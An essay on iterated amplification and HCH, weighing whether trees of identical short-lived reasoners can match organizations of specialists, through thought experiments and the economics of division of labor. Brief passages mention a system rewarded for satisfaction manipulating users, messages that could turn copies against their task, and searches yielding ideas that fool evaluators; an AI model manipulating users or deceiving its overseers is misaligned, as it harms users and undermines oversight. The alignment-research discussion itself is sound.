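# Can trees of identical reasoners match organizations of specialists? Division of labor and the limits of iterated amplification

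## What amplification trees are, and why specialization is raised against them

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do well nor judge reliably. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it in a series of posts from 2016 on and in a 2018 paper. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI assistant, the assistant learns to imitate the group's answers, and the person repeats the process with the improved assistant. The work behind a single answer can be traced as a tree, called an amplification tree, with the original question at the top, each question's subquestions below it, and the same reasoner at every fork.

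Supporters of amplification often point to firms and other institutions, in which groups of ordinary people do what none of them could do alone. But firms rely on specialists. Some have spent twenty years on tax law or turbine blades, and others know things about one factory or customer that nobody else knows. The nodes of an amplification tree are all copies of the same person, and each works for minutes or hours and then ends. People disagree about how far a tree can get without specialists, and so about how much can be inferred about trees from the success of firms.

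### How the method works

Machine learning needs a signal of how well the system is doing. A program can supply that signal for winning at Go, and a person can supply it for labeling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither can, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of the situation to judge whether the system acted well, and waiting years for the results is too slow. Developers therefore tend to use a measurable proxy, which may fail once a system optimizes hard for it. For example, a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may end up manipulating the users.

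Their alternative involves a human expert, H, and a model, X. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help answer it. X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these exchanges writes an answer to Q. The combined system of H and several copies of X is written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X). In the second stage, called distillation, X trains on the question-answer pairs that the combined system produced, until it can give similar answers by itself in one quick step.

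At the start X answers at random, so the combined system is no better than H alone. X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then rely on X for those and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. After many rounds, if all goes well, X approximates the output of an enormous team of copies of H, even though nobody runs more than one level of the tree at a time. The tree is a means of training X, and X need not reason in small pieces itself. Christiano and his co-authors expect that it may learn to treat a problem as a whole.

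One of their test tasks shows how the reach grows. Take a shuffling rule σ that sends each of 64 items to another item, and ask where item x ends up after sixteen applications. H need only know that sixteen applications are eight applications followed by eight more:

σ<sup>16</sup>(x) = σ<sup>8</sup>(σ<sup>8</sup>(x)).

So H asks X where x lands after eight steps, and then where that item lands after eight more. Once X has learned to answer for sixteen, H can do the same for thirty-two. Christiano and colleagues found that the method learned this task and four similar ones, such as finding the shortest path through a network, almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

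That result is good evidence about the stability of the training loop but almost no evidence about people. A short hand-written program played the part of H, and each task had a perfect way of splitting the question that was known in advance. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking in general can be split into small subtasks, each solvable by someone who does not know the larger problem. The method depends on some version of this hypothesis.

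### A small tree, and an infinite one

Christiano's standard example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Suppose the assistant can't answer this directly. The person at the top instead asks how to measure solubility, and learns that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a liter (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. These steps form a tree with one root and three leaves, which can answer a question that no single leaf could.

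The tree produced the comparison, but both figures were already in the assistant. If the solubility of sugar had been missing, the person could have split the question further, and might have reached a theory of crystals and solvents or a request for a beaker and a scale to measure it. Much of the argument about specialists concerns cases like this, where the answer depends on something that a particular person has learned and H has not.

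HCH, which stands recursively for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an amplification tree with no limit. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man named Hugh who owns a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The definition works only if the questions get smaller at each step, because if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the consultations never end and nobody works on the question. Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to state precisely what a person's enlightened judgment would be, while granting that it has plenty of problems.

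In this basic form, a copy receives one question, returns one answer and disappears. A richer variant, strong HCH, lifts several of these restrictions. Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide up reasoning, describes the additions in steps in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A message may contain a pointer, a label for some data that the recipient can open or pass along unopened. Without pointers, the first copy could not receive a list of a million items, let alone have it sorted. Pointers may also refer to agents, so a copy can question another copy, send it a follow-up, or let a third copy consult it. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of the program, adds a shared external memory that every copy can read and write. With these tools the copies can carry out any computation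 that a computer can, even if each copy only performs a mechanical step of it.

When the agents in a conversation are people, no one can freeze a worker's mind at a certain moment and resume it several times. Ought proposes to have a different worker handle each message, with the written record of what went before, and accepts that anything the earlier worker had in mind but did not write down is lost.

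### Why the sessions are short

Each copy works for a limited time. H gets fifteen minutes in Ought's review, and Christiano often assumes a day. When the time is up, the copy ends, and only what it wrote in its answer or notes remains.

The main reason is that distillation needs enough examples of H at work to train a model of H, and longer examples take more labor to collect. At 2,000 working hours a year, a million ten-minute samples take about 83 years of human labor, which a few hundred people can supply in a few months. The same labor yields only eight ten-year samples, and the first arrives after ten years. Training on the short samples doesn't prepare a model to run for much longer, because a person in the tenth year of a project is in states of mind that never occur in the first ten minutes of any task.

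Oversight is another reason. Zhu describes starting with a deliberately restricted system, for example one with little time to reflect, so that it can't do anything dangerous that its overseer would miss. The later, stronger systems then come from combining many runs of a system that people had reason to trust.

A session must also be long enough for the copy to read what it needs and still get something done. If understanding the state of a project takes a week and the session lasts a week, each copy will spend the whole session catching up and then hand over to a successor who does the same.

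### What organizations get from specialists

Christiano and colleagues compare coordinating copies to organizing a team of people, and they cite the success of human organizations to support their key assumption, that several copies together can do better than one. They also give reasons to think copies are easier to coordinate than people. The copies need not be efficient, since even a ten percent improvement over a single copy gives X something to learn from. They also need not work at the same time, and they have no careers or office politics to manage.

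Zhu goes further and argues that even basic HCH could reproduce the output of any corporation. On Zhu's account, a chain of short-lived copies, each passing its progress to the next, can emulate one person thinking for a very long time. Several such chains can emulate a team, and a corporation is teams of teams. The argument depends on the first step. If twenty years of practice changes how a person works in ways that notes can't capture, the copies will have excellent notes but still work as amateurs.

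How serious this is depends on what the specialists contributed. Organizations gain at least four things from them. A tree of identical copies lacks two of these by construction, namely skill from long practice and the matching of people to tasks. It only partly lacks the other two, which are local knowledge and less effort spent on learning.

The most familiar gain from specialization is more efficient learning. A hospital that employs a cardiologist relies on one long education for thirty years. AI Impacts, a research group that has cataloged the advantages of groups over individuals, notes that teaching someone a task often takes less effort than leaving them to work it out, so knowledge that one member has acquired speeds up the others. In a tree, every copy that needs cardiology must read up on it afresh, because the last copy to do so no longer exists. Good notes shorten the reading,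 and a question may need only one page of them. The tree therefore still benefits from written knowledge, but not from having a member who has already read it.

Practice, unlike reading, builds tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced radiologist, for example, may see at a glance that a scan is abnormal and be unable to say how they know. No copy practices anything for longer than one session, so the tree has the skills H already had and no copy can build new ones over years. A tree of radiologists would read scans very well but would have little legal training. Distillation improves the model X from round to round, but X learns from answers produced by groups whose members lacked the missing skills.

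Local knowledge, a term from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine in a plant runs hot or which supplier is about to fail. The people on the spot have it, but it is hard to pass on. Copies in a tree have only what H remembered at the moment of copying and whatever the question, data and tools provide. They lack local knowledge more because they are isolated than because they are identical. A builder can reduce the problem by giving the tree more information about the world, as long as someone or something has recorded it.

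People also differ in talent. AI Impacts observes that people with different skills can, through specialization and trade, produce things that none of them could have produced alone. A manager can give a geometry problem to someone who is good at geometry. In a tree of identical copies, if H is poor at geometry, so are the copy that receives the geometry subquestion and the copy that checks its work.

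### The objection, stated in full

The worry about specialization usually appears in passing, in comment threads and asides. Set out as an argument, it goes as follows.

1. Organizations outperform their individual members in large part because they contain specialists.
2. Much of what specialists contribute takes years to build, and some of it resists being put into words.
3. Every node of an amplification tree is the same H, and no node outlasts the session limit.
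4. So if H lacks a specialist's ability, no node will have it, and the tree must make up for it with messages and notes among nodes that all lack it.
5. For some of the work that people will want from advanced AI, messages and notes are not an adequate substitute.
6. Therefore amplification trees will fall short of organizations of specialists on that work, and the record of such organizations overstates what trees can do.

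The first two premises are claims about human work, and economists and researchers who study expertise have a good deal of evidence on them. Premise 3 describes the design, though a builder could change it by putting differently trained reasoners at different nodes. Premise 4 follows from premise 3 when the ability takes longer than one session to acquire. The argument depends most on premise 5, because a defender of amplification can grant the first four and reply that a very large number of generalists with very good notes would eventually match the specialists.

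The word "adequate" in premise 5 covers two different objections. The strong one is that a tree cannot reach some abilities at all, however many copies it contains. Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction. A policy is a way of responding to inputs, and a division of all possible policies into a lower and an upper set is an obstruction if no amount of amplification can turn any policy in the lower set into one at least as good as any policy in the upper set. Anyone who makes the strong objection needs an example of an ability that requires a policy in the upper set, which is why the discussion has produced hard test cases, such as having people who have never encountered calculus write a textbook on general relativity.

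The weak form of the objection is that a tree can match specialists but takes much more work to do so. When asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each copy has one day and may ask ten questions, paulfchristiano guessed that it was in the right range for getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies may use pointers. He added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree contains more than a billion one-day sessions, equivalent to one person working every day for about three million years. Physicists with ordinary careers made the same progress with far less total work.

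Cost matters because, according to Zhu, the program aims to build assistants that only try to help their operators and are also competitive with AI built without such safeguards. If the safe method produces a markedly weaker system for the same money, developers in a race will be tempted to use the method without safeguards. A trained system that could do a specialist's work, but only at a thousand times the price, would fail this standard.

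A wasteful tree does not necessarily make a wasteful product, because distillation compresses each level before the next one begins, so nobody runs the billion sessions. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, amplification required about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training, plus modestly more training steps. A proponent of the weak form therefore has to show that the waste survives distillation. It might survive because the model must learn to answer every subquestion the tree relies on, as well as the questions anyone cares about, and a roundabout way of doing a specialist's job may generate many strange subquestions. Errors also accumulate. If an answer depends on ten subanswers, each independently right 99 percent of the time, all ten are right only about 90 percent of the time, and every further level repeats the loss unless the copies spend effort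 on checking. The toy experiments barely tested either problem, since their tasks needed no expertise and came with short, clean decompositions.

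## Thought experiments: can short-lived generalists do what a trained expert does?

Nobody can run a tree of a billion one-day sessions, so Christiano and the critics of amplification have mostly debated premise 5 through imagined cases. A critic names a task that seems to need a trained expert, and Christiano suggests a way to break it into pieces that an untrained person could handle in one session. If a piece still looks too hard, the critic names it as the next task. Christiano has said that his optimism comes from playing this game and finding it very hard to get stuck.

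The cases apply to the trained model as well as to the tree. Each round of training teaches the model to imitate some arrangement of H's sessions, so if no arrangement can do a task, the method gives the model nothing to learn it from.

### A textbook by people who have never met calculus

Christiano described one of the hardest cases himself in a 2016 post. Copies of H, who works for one day and has never encountered calculus, must write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. There may be no way to take one copy from algebra to curved spacetime in a single day so that it can write the book itself. In that case, the copies would have to understand the theory collectively, without any one of them understanding it, and still write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard. He considered ideas slightly too complicated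 for any one copy the most interesting obstruction to study, and thought ordinary methods of collaboration mostly fail to address it.

A system that is supposed to go far beyond its human will eventually need ideas as remote from H as general relativity is from someone who knows only algebra. H's ignorance of calculus is therefore a reasonable assumption, even though a builder could choose an H who knows physics, because there will be no better-educated H to choose when the system needs those more remote ideas.

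Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a longtime critic of the method, made a similar argument in 2018. His copies are smart but start out knowing only arithmetic, and each can get as far as algebra by the end of its one day. He asked how a system of such copies would invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training a neural network that uses the curvature of its error (how the slope changes as one adjusts the network) without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives that describes it. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would convey it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design, whereas one can explain a second derivative as acceleration to anyone who has ridden in a car. Even if a suitable metaphor existed, he thought a person without calculus would be very unlikely to come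 up with it.

He added the condition that the copies may not operate a computer by hand, following rules they don't understand, while that computer runs some other AI. Copies with a shared memory can carry out any computation, so without this condition they could trivially meet every challenge of this sort. The condition also matters for safety. A tree is supposed to be trustworthy because it consists of well-meaning people, but people who only manipulate symbols can't tell whether the algorithm they are running serves good or bad ends. Yudkowsky called such a tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who uses a rulebook to produce Chinese replies without understanding them.

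Christiano disputes part of this. He argues that systems go wrong through specific harmful kinds of optimization, so a tree that avoids those will be safe even if no copy in it understands everything. That may be right, but it still rules out running an unknown AI by hand, so both of them are asking what the copies can achieve through steps that make sense to the copies taking them.

Christiano argues that formal knowledge is well suited to being divided among copies. Once calculus is written down as definitions and rules, each copy can handle a different rule. Copies can even pass around an object such as "the theory that reality is the only thing satisfying constraints A and B", where one copy knows what A is and another knows what B is. On this view, a trained physicist's intuition is a shortcut to conclusions that formal reasoning would also reach, but much more slowly, and a tree can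 make up for the slowness by using more copies.

This argument is most convincing about checking. A mathematical proof can be expanded into steps so small that a clerk could verify each one, and a thousand clerks could then verify a proof that none of them understands. The argument is less convincing about discovery, because following the rules of calculus doesn't lead anyone to invent the limit or to describe gravity as curvature. For creative leaps, Christiano falls back on brute force, in which some copies propose many ideas and others evaluate them. He grants that this is risky, since a powerful search may turn up a bad idea that fools the evaluators. His approach therefore depends on judging ideas without being fooled. That may well be easier than having the insight, but nobody has shown that people who don't know calculus can judge a proposed foundation for it.

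### When catching up takes most of the session

A copy has to understand the state of the work before it can add to it. One participant in the debate compared research with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The algorithm can stop after any step and leave a single table of numbers containing everything the next step needs. Research in science and engineering seldom leaves such a complete record. The next move depends partly on abandoned attempts and past judgments about which directions look promising, and a new copy has no quick way to absorb them. Christiano answered that the copies should divide up this background too, so that none of them has to absorb all of it, but he called it an open question whether that works.

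Another participant pointed to Slate Star Codex's *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story with some useful arithmetic. An alchemist explains why an art can stop advancing. Its masters live for seventy years. A student absorbs old discoveries ten times as fast as the masters made them, but can discover nothing new until he has absorbed them all. If one master leaves behind K years' worth of research, the next leaves

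K′ = K + (70 − K/10),

where the part in brackets is the life that remains after study. The stock grows from 70 years to 133, then to about 190, and creeps toward 700, at which point study would fill a whole life. The fiftieth master in the line has about five months left for research of his own.

The limit on research progress is a worker's lifespan multiplied by the ratio of learning speed to discovery speed. With the same ratio, workers who live for one day can never get beyond ten days' worth of research. The participant who cited the story thought thirty-minute lives would be far more constraining than real careers, but that a week might be enough if a copy could absorb the tree's earlier progress in a day or two.

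To build on twenty years of one researcher's work, or about 5,000 working days, a one-day copy needs notes it can learn from more than 5,000 times as fast as the researcher made the discoveries. Ratios in the thousands are not absurd. A character in the story remarks that it may take a century to invent the flying buttress and only weeks for other architects to understand it. But a buttress is a single device that one can draw, and the judgment of when a wall needs one probably can't be passed on nearly that fast. The alchemist also proposes editors, who do no research and only rewrite the textbooks. Editors who double the speed of learning double the ceiling, to 1,400 years. But they can only rewrite what they have had time to understand, and in a tree their sessions end too. Human specialists could get around this limit by writing such documents for the tree beforehand.

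In most fields, people can contribute without mastering everything, though the calculation assumes they can't. The alchemist himself concedes that one architect can work on walls while another works on windows. Human science gets past the ceiling by giving each scientist a part of the subject that takes years to master, whereas a tree would need parts that a copy can master early in a session. So the disagreement is about how small the parts can get before nobody can do anything useful with one.

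Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, has an argument that very small slices won't do. A person who understands a problem better also asks better questions about it, so the value of each answer grows with what the person already understands. If each answer adds a fraction c to current understanding, then after t questions understanding has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)<sup>t</sup>.

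A copy in a short session gets excellent answers from the tree below it but has time for only a few questions. If it asks twenty, and each improves its understanding by half, its understanding grows about 3,300-fold. A single long-lived thinker has nobody to ask and might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, but it would still overtake the copy after roughly 16,000 questions. At half a minute per question, that takes less than a month of full-time work, and the thinker has decades. Harth concludes that HCH would probably not be superintelligent unless it resorted to brute force.

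The numbers above are only illustrative, and the model leaves out the important possibility of passing on notes. A copy near the end of its session can write down what it has learned and what it would ask next, and a fresh copy can continue from there, so a chain of copies can ask any number of questions. Harth replies that copies can communicate only through text, and that a copy who reads the result of a thousand hours of thought hasn't done the thinking. The limit on the number of questions therefore matters only to the extent that notes fail to put the reader in the writer's position. Notes in mathematics often come close to doing this, but it is hard to do for abilities that nobody knows how to write down.

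### Skill that stays inside one brain

Slate Star Codex gives another example. A soldier knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but admits that he is not as good a general as Caesar. Caesar could see at a glance that a line of troops was about to break, and he had no way to put that skill into a book.

In *Intuition* (2020), Harth describes such abilities as primitives, meaning things a brain can do in one step as far as its owner can tell, since the owner sees only the result and not the computation. Examples are catching a ball and a chess master's sense that a position is promising. Harth thinks all thinking consists of such steps, and that people speak of intuition when they can't justify the result afterwards. This matters for amplification because nobody can split a primitive into subquestions. People acquire primitives mostly through long experience, so a tree has to rely largely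 on the ones H already has.

That is an informal version of an argument Christiano had already made precise. His 2016 post includes a provable obstruction, a barrier that no amount of amplification can cross.

1. H's brain holds a random function f. For every string of zeros and ones, f has a value of zero or one, as if somebody had flipped a coin for each string.
2. The only way to learn a value of f is to ask H. H takes in the string at one bit per second and then gives the value.
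3. A session lasts N seconds. H can therefore take in at most N bits, and can give values of f only for strings of that length or shorter.
4. Imagine a table listing f for all strings of up to N bits, and consider every policy that somebody could carry out with the help of this table. These policies form the lower set. If an assistant belongs to the lower set, then so does the combined system of H and that assistant, because the table covers whatever the assistant knows about f and whatever H could contribute in a session. Amplification never leads out of the lower set.
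5. The table is no help with a string of N + 1 bits, since the coin flip for that string is independent of all the others. Any policy that needs such a value is out of reach.

With one-hour sessions, N is 3,600. If the string has 3,601 bits, two copies of H can each take half of it, but the values they report are unrelated to the value for the whole string. A million copies would do no better, although one H with one extra second could give the answer.

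So the strong form of the objection is true of at least one ability. Christiano then asks how much it matters if a system lacks f. If f is arbitrary, other random bits would work just as well. If f records what H cares about, the system would have a cruder idea of human values, but he thinks it could still understand that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control, and it could learn more from them later. Lacking f is a bigger problem if f records how to act effectively, for instance how to make accurate predictions, because a rival system that knew f might outcompete one that didn't.

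A specialist's skill looks like the bad case, since it is valuable because it helps, but unlike f, it isn't random. A radiologist learned to read scans from a finite number of them, and the patterns in those scans are still there for another learner to find. The proof needs coin flips because they have no pattern, so it doesn't show that any real expertise is out of reach. It does illustrate a bottleneck that real expertise shares: some skills work only on the whole input, and are useless to a worker who can't take it all in.

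### The translator who sees only fragments

In the random-function case, limited time restricts how much H can take in. Christiano later proposed restricting it deliberately, for security. *Universality and security amplification* considers messages that would turn a copy against its task, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the whole project. Adding copies doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one of them will persuade all of them. His remedy is to break every question into pieces too simple to contain such an attack. Each copy reads one small piece and handles the rest through pointers, which it passes on without reading what they refer to.

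The pieces would be very small. Christiano feels fairly safe in assuming that none of 10<sup>8</sup> possible messages contains an attack, and unsafe about 10<sup>30</sup>. The AI researcher William Saunders calculated that this range corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, and named the arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. Under high-bandwidth oversight, H reads as much as the session allows. Low-bandwidth oversight allows so few possible inputs that one could record H's answer to each in advance and replace H with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth copies of H could do it.

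Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano about the method in long comment threads, asked how an expert translator would fare in such a tree. The translator learned by reading a vast number of English phrases alongside their French versions. She can't inspect what she learned and can use it only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind, so if the tree shows her a few words at a time, she can't use most of her skill.

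Christiano would keep breaking the task down even though he expects the translations to get worse. After enough rounds, the system may not know French at all and may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He calls the H that remains an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion or so most common questions.

Dai objected that an ordinary neural network, trained on pairs of sentences, would then translate better than a tree of expert translators. The only remedy he could think of was to have the copies carry out the network's arithmetic by hand. Each copy would then act as a "human transistor", and its knowledge of the language would go unused.

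Christiano thought it would be better for the tree to work out what the original sentence means and then look for a sentence in the other language with the same meaning. Dai asked how this would work for a sentence about a man's class, in which some of the undisciplined children could sit still only for a few seconds at a time. Christiano's procedure tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, the tree works out what each part could plausibly mean, what each pair of meanings would mean together, and how likely somebody is to have intended that combined meaning. It then applies the same procedure to the parts. Further down, copies answer questions such as whether a phrase is an idiom, or in what contexts similar phrases occur in a large collection of text.

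Dai's sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to make the first cut and about 1.8 billion ways to cut it all the way down to single words. But it contains only 210 different unbroken stretches of words. A tree that works everything out afresh has to deal with all 1.8 billion ways, while one that remembers its earlier answers has to deal with only the 210 stretches, multiplied by the number of candidate meanings. So the procedure isn't hopeless, although no copy ever reads the sentence in the ordinary way. Dai had chosen the sentence for a subtle ambiguity. Christiano thought the tree would have to go much deeper to find the less obvious reading, and might find it only by searching a very large database for similar usage.

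One of Dai's further objections concerned concepts that H lacks. Implicature, for example, is the linguists' term for what a speaker conveys without stating it, as "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed. If H doesn't have this concept, no copy does. Running the same question several times can catch a careless mistake but not a gap that all the copies share. Another participant, who had suggested such repetition, granted that the tree might have to reinvent linguistics to recover from such a gap.

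He also asked how a tree would learn from its mistakes. Suppose a customer sends back a batch of bad translations. In a neural network, training traces the error back through all the connections and adjusts each one a little. In a tree, H never changes, and the error may lie anywhere in two huge subtrees, one that estimated the likelihood of meaning A and one that estimated the likelihood of meaning B. A programmer with faulty translation software can recognize a nonsensical intermediate result because they know the language, but a copy that sees only fragments can't. One suggestion in the thread was to start from the corrected answer and ask at each step how the subanswers would have had to differ. That takes only one visit to each step, but Dai pointed out that several different changes would often repair the same step, and the correct final answer doesn't show which one is right.

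Christiano expected to handle these failures differently, by adding them to a store of experience and relying on whatever mechanism makes decisions from that store. Dai asked whether this mechanism was some sort of linguistics or a general ability to do science. He observed that if it was science, no particular task could ever count against the method. A defender could answer any proposed task by saying that the tree would do the science and invent the tools.

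As I read the exchange, Christiano showed that translation can be decomposed in theory, but nobody has shown how good the resulting translations would be.

Perception raises the same difficulty. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. A debater who says it shows a cat must support this with simpler claims, such as that two lines meet at a certain angle to form an ear. The debate continues until the disagreement comes down to one pixel, which a judge may look at. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as a strong sign that a tree could classify pictures. A critic replied that the game works only for differences people can describe. Most people can tell two similar-looking acquaintances apart in photographs, but few could say how, so they would have no simpler claims to offer in a debate.

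### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

People who doubt that thought can always be broken into steps often bring up Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for answers that seemed to come from nowhere. *Intuition* quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who mentions him as a hard case for factored cognition. The example also came up in discussion of ascription universality. *Towards formalizing universality* says, roughly, that a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any simpler computation. If HCH has it, HCH should know whatever a theorem-proving program that reasons like Ramanujan knows, but it is unclear how explicit reasoning in words would produce that knowledge.

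In the best-known story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street where the house numbers on one side of a certain house add up to the same total as those on the other side. Ramanujan said that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. The flash looks less mysterious when one does the algebra. If the house is number x and the last one is number n, the condition becomes

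(2n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 8x<sup>2</sup> = 1,

which belongs to a famous family called Pell's equations, and mathematicians solve these with continued fractions. A commenter argued that an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute, and that Ramanujan had worked with continued fractions for much of his life. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, the mathematician who went through the proofs of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and who is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

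This is a good answer to the idea that genius can't come from ordinary steps, but it doesn't answer the objection about specialists. If Ramanujan's speed came from hundreds or thousands of hours of practice with one kind of mathematics, a copy with a one-day session never gets that practice. A tree could retrace his steps once somebody had written them out, as later mathematicians have done for most of his results, but he needed the practice to choose those steps.

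### Learning the skill again inside the tree

Christiano has several replies to these cases, some of which answer the objection more fully than others. One is that the tree can relearn the skill. He agrees that when an ability exists only in the trained connections of H's brain and works only on whole inputs, copies who see fragments can't get it by asking H. They have to rebuild it from scratch.

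For formal subjects, this seems a strong reply to the strong form of the objection. General relativity and Hessian-free optimization are written down in full, and nobody in these exchanges named any mathematics that people can write down but that short-lived workers could not use, however many there were. The critics can fairly answer that nobody has shown how to divide the work among such workers either. But a claim that it is impossible still needs an argument, since the only proof offered is about coin flips.

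The weak form is hardly affected. Rebuilding a subject means repeating work that took specialists whole careers, with workers who must relearn the background every day. Christiano guessed that a tree might get from no calculus to general relativity in about a billion sessions, which gives a fair idea of the amount of work involved.

The reply fails completely for French, because nobody can work out the French word for butter just by thinking. A tree with no access to the outside world can't acquire a skill that consists of facts about the world, so the strong form is true of such a tree.

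### Learning from data instead of from H

Christiano answers that amplification is supposed to supply a good policy for handling data, not facts of this kind. H doesn't need to know French if the tree can consult dictionaries, bilingual texts and human translators, and the copies can work out how to use them. The system can store what it learns in a growing memory. On this view, the question is whether a large enough group of people who had never trained for a task could still do it, given the data.

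This makes it much more plausible that the tree could handle the translator case. A critic must now argue that the copies would be bad at learning in general, not just that H knows something the tree doesn't.

Some of the strong form of the objection remains, because the reply depends on data. Bilingual texts exist because translators publish their work, but much of what a foreman knows about the machines in one plant exists only in the foreman's memory. A better policy for handling records won't help where no record exists and nobody can make one.

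Even where records exist, the patterns in them may have no structure that a person can make out. Neural networks are good at finding such patterns, but often without making them understandable. Christiano's example is a black box containing a random circuit of twenty logic gates. An observer can feed in inputs and watch the outputs, but at some point can only guess and check. A tree can do this too, but Christiano wants to minimize trial and error and use it carefully, because a search for whatever works may find things that work for the wrong reasons. For such skills, the tree may be able to match the specialist only by using the kind of search that makes ordinary machine learning hard to trust, and each pattern found this way would need its own safety argument.

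He admits that no one knows much about this. If amplification works well, he thinks it is about equally likely to rest on a small core of reasoning that people understand or on a messy core learned from human examples. Only with the first could anyone predict which skills a tree could learn. How much a learner can do with written sources alone is partly an empirical question, and researchers have since tested it by giving language models a grammar book and asking them to translate.

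### Letting the tree be wasteful

Christiano relies on distillation to answer the weak form. The tree may be wasteful, because only the distilled model has to compete. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, however, he agreed that even a tenfold slowdown in that model compared with rival systems would be nearly fatal.

Distillation can remove the waste only if learning all the subtasks is not much harder than learning the task itself. Dai argued that translation fails this condition. Networks had learned to translate from examples, but translating by way of meanings required a model to learn a good deal of linguistics, which as far as he knew no network could do at the time. If the model can't learn the subtasks, training fails at that point, however well the unlimited tree would have done. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on the method. Without it, one could solve the whole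 problem of building safe AI by handing it to HCH.

The translation example is less convincing now, because current language models can discuss idiom and implicature about as readily as they translate, so the roundabout route no longer requires anything they can't learn. A better example from the same thread is predicting some property of a molecule, which a network can learn to do from measurements. A tree whose H knows physics would naturally split the task into the steps of a quantum-mechanical simulation, which is much harder for a model to learn than predicting the property directly. If H doesn't know physics, the tree would first have to discover quantum mechanics.

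I think this is the most damaging of the cases, because it doesn't depend on any barrier to what an unlimited tree could do.

The method can fail even when the tree gets the right answer, because the shortcut is easy to learn from examples but the longer procedure is not. The same is probably true of tacit skills in general.

Christiano responded that the tree should find whatever structure lets an ordinary network make the prediction, and needn't simulate the molecule. Where that structure is opaque, he said, somebody has to argue separately that using it is safe. A participant then asked why H shouldn't just train a separate network on the measurements, check it as carefully as possible, and give it to the copies as a tool in the next round. Christiano said things could end up looking that way, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. Such a network would be a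 specialist in the ordinary sense, with long training on one kind of data, and the copies of H would consult it for answers that would take them too much work to reach themselves.

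## Economic theory: what specialization saves, and what copying changes

A copy of H that consults a specially trained network is like a shopkeeper who hires an accountant, because both use learning that has already happened elsewhere. Since 1776 economists have identified several distinct savings from such arrangements. A tree of copies gets some of these savings with almost no extra effort, but it hardly gets others at all.

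### Pins and wages

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory. According to *Inefficiencies in the division of labour in human societies* (Diehl and Preisendörfer, 2025), Smith thought that an experienced worker alone could make at most 20 pins a day. Ten workers who divided the job into about 18 operations made more than 48,000. That is more than 4,800 each, at least 240 times what one worker could make alone.

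Adam Smith gave three reasons why dividing labor raises output. People who do one operation all day get better at it, lose no time switching between kinds of work, and are more likely to think of a machine that would do the operation for them.

The tree misses most of the first gain, because a copy that has drawn wire for an hour disappears, and its skill is lost. The tree never loses time switching jobs, since each copy has only one, but every copy has to start from scratch, which can take longer than switching. The tree benefits more from machines, because a copy can write a program and leave it in the shared memory for every later copy to run. Someone still has to notice that the program is worth writing, and Smith thought people noticed such things through long attention to one operation. His figures don't separate the three gains, so we can't tell from them how much of the factor of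 240 a tree would keep.

Smith also feared that a lifetime of such work made people "stupid and ignorant". Diehl and Preisendörfer add that car makers have given assembly-line workers a wider range of tasks since the 1980s, partly because so many quit or stayed away. A copy that exists for an hour won't quit or stay away, so a builder can divide the work into much smaller tasks than a factory manager could.

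Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, pointed out in 1832 that dividing work saves money even if nobody learns anything from it. A worker who does a whole job must have the skill for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even during the routine parts. For example, if a job takes one hour of skilled work at €100 an hour and seven hours of routine work at €20 an hour, an expert who does all of it costs €800, while an expert and an assistant who divide it cost €240.

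A tree of identical copies loses the saving that comes from giving easy tasks to cheaper workers. The same H that settles a point of law also alphabetizes the exhibits, at the same price per minute. The waste is trivial if H is cheap to run, but it matters if H is a very large model and a small one could have sorted the exhibits.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) weighs Babbage's saving against the cost of hand-offs between workers. Combining two tasks into one job avoids a hand-off, but it leaves one of the worker's skills idle while the worker uses the other. If hand-offs cost nothing, it would be cheapest to make every task a separate job. AI may bring firms closer to this by summarizing what one worker did and drafting the documents that the next one needs. A tree consists almost entirely of hand-offs, so its efficiency depends heavily on how well copies write such summaries and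 how fast other copies can absorb them.

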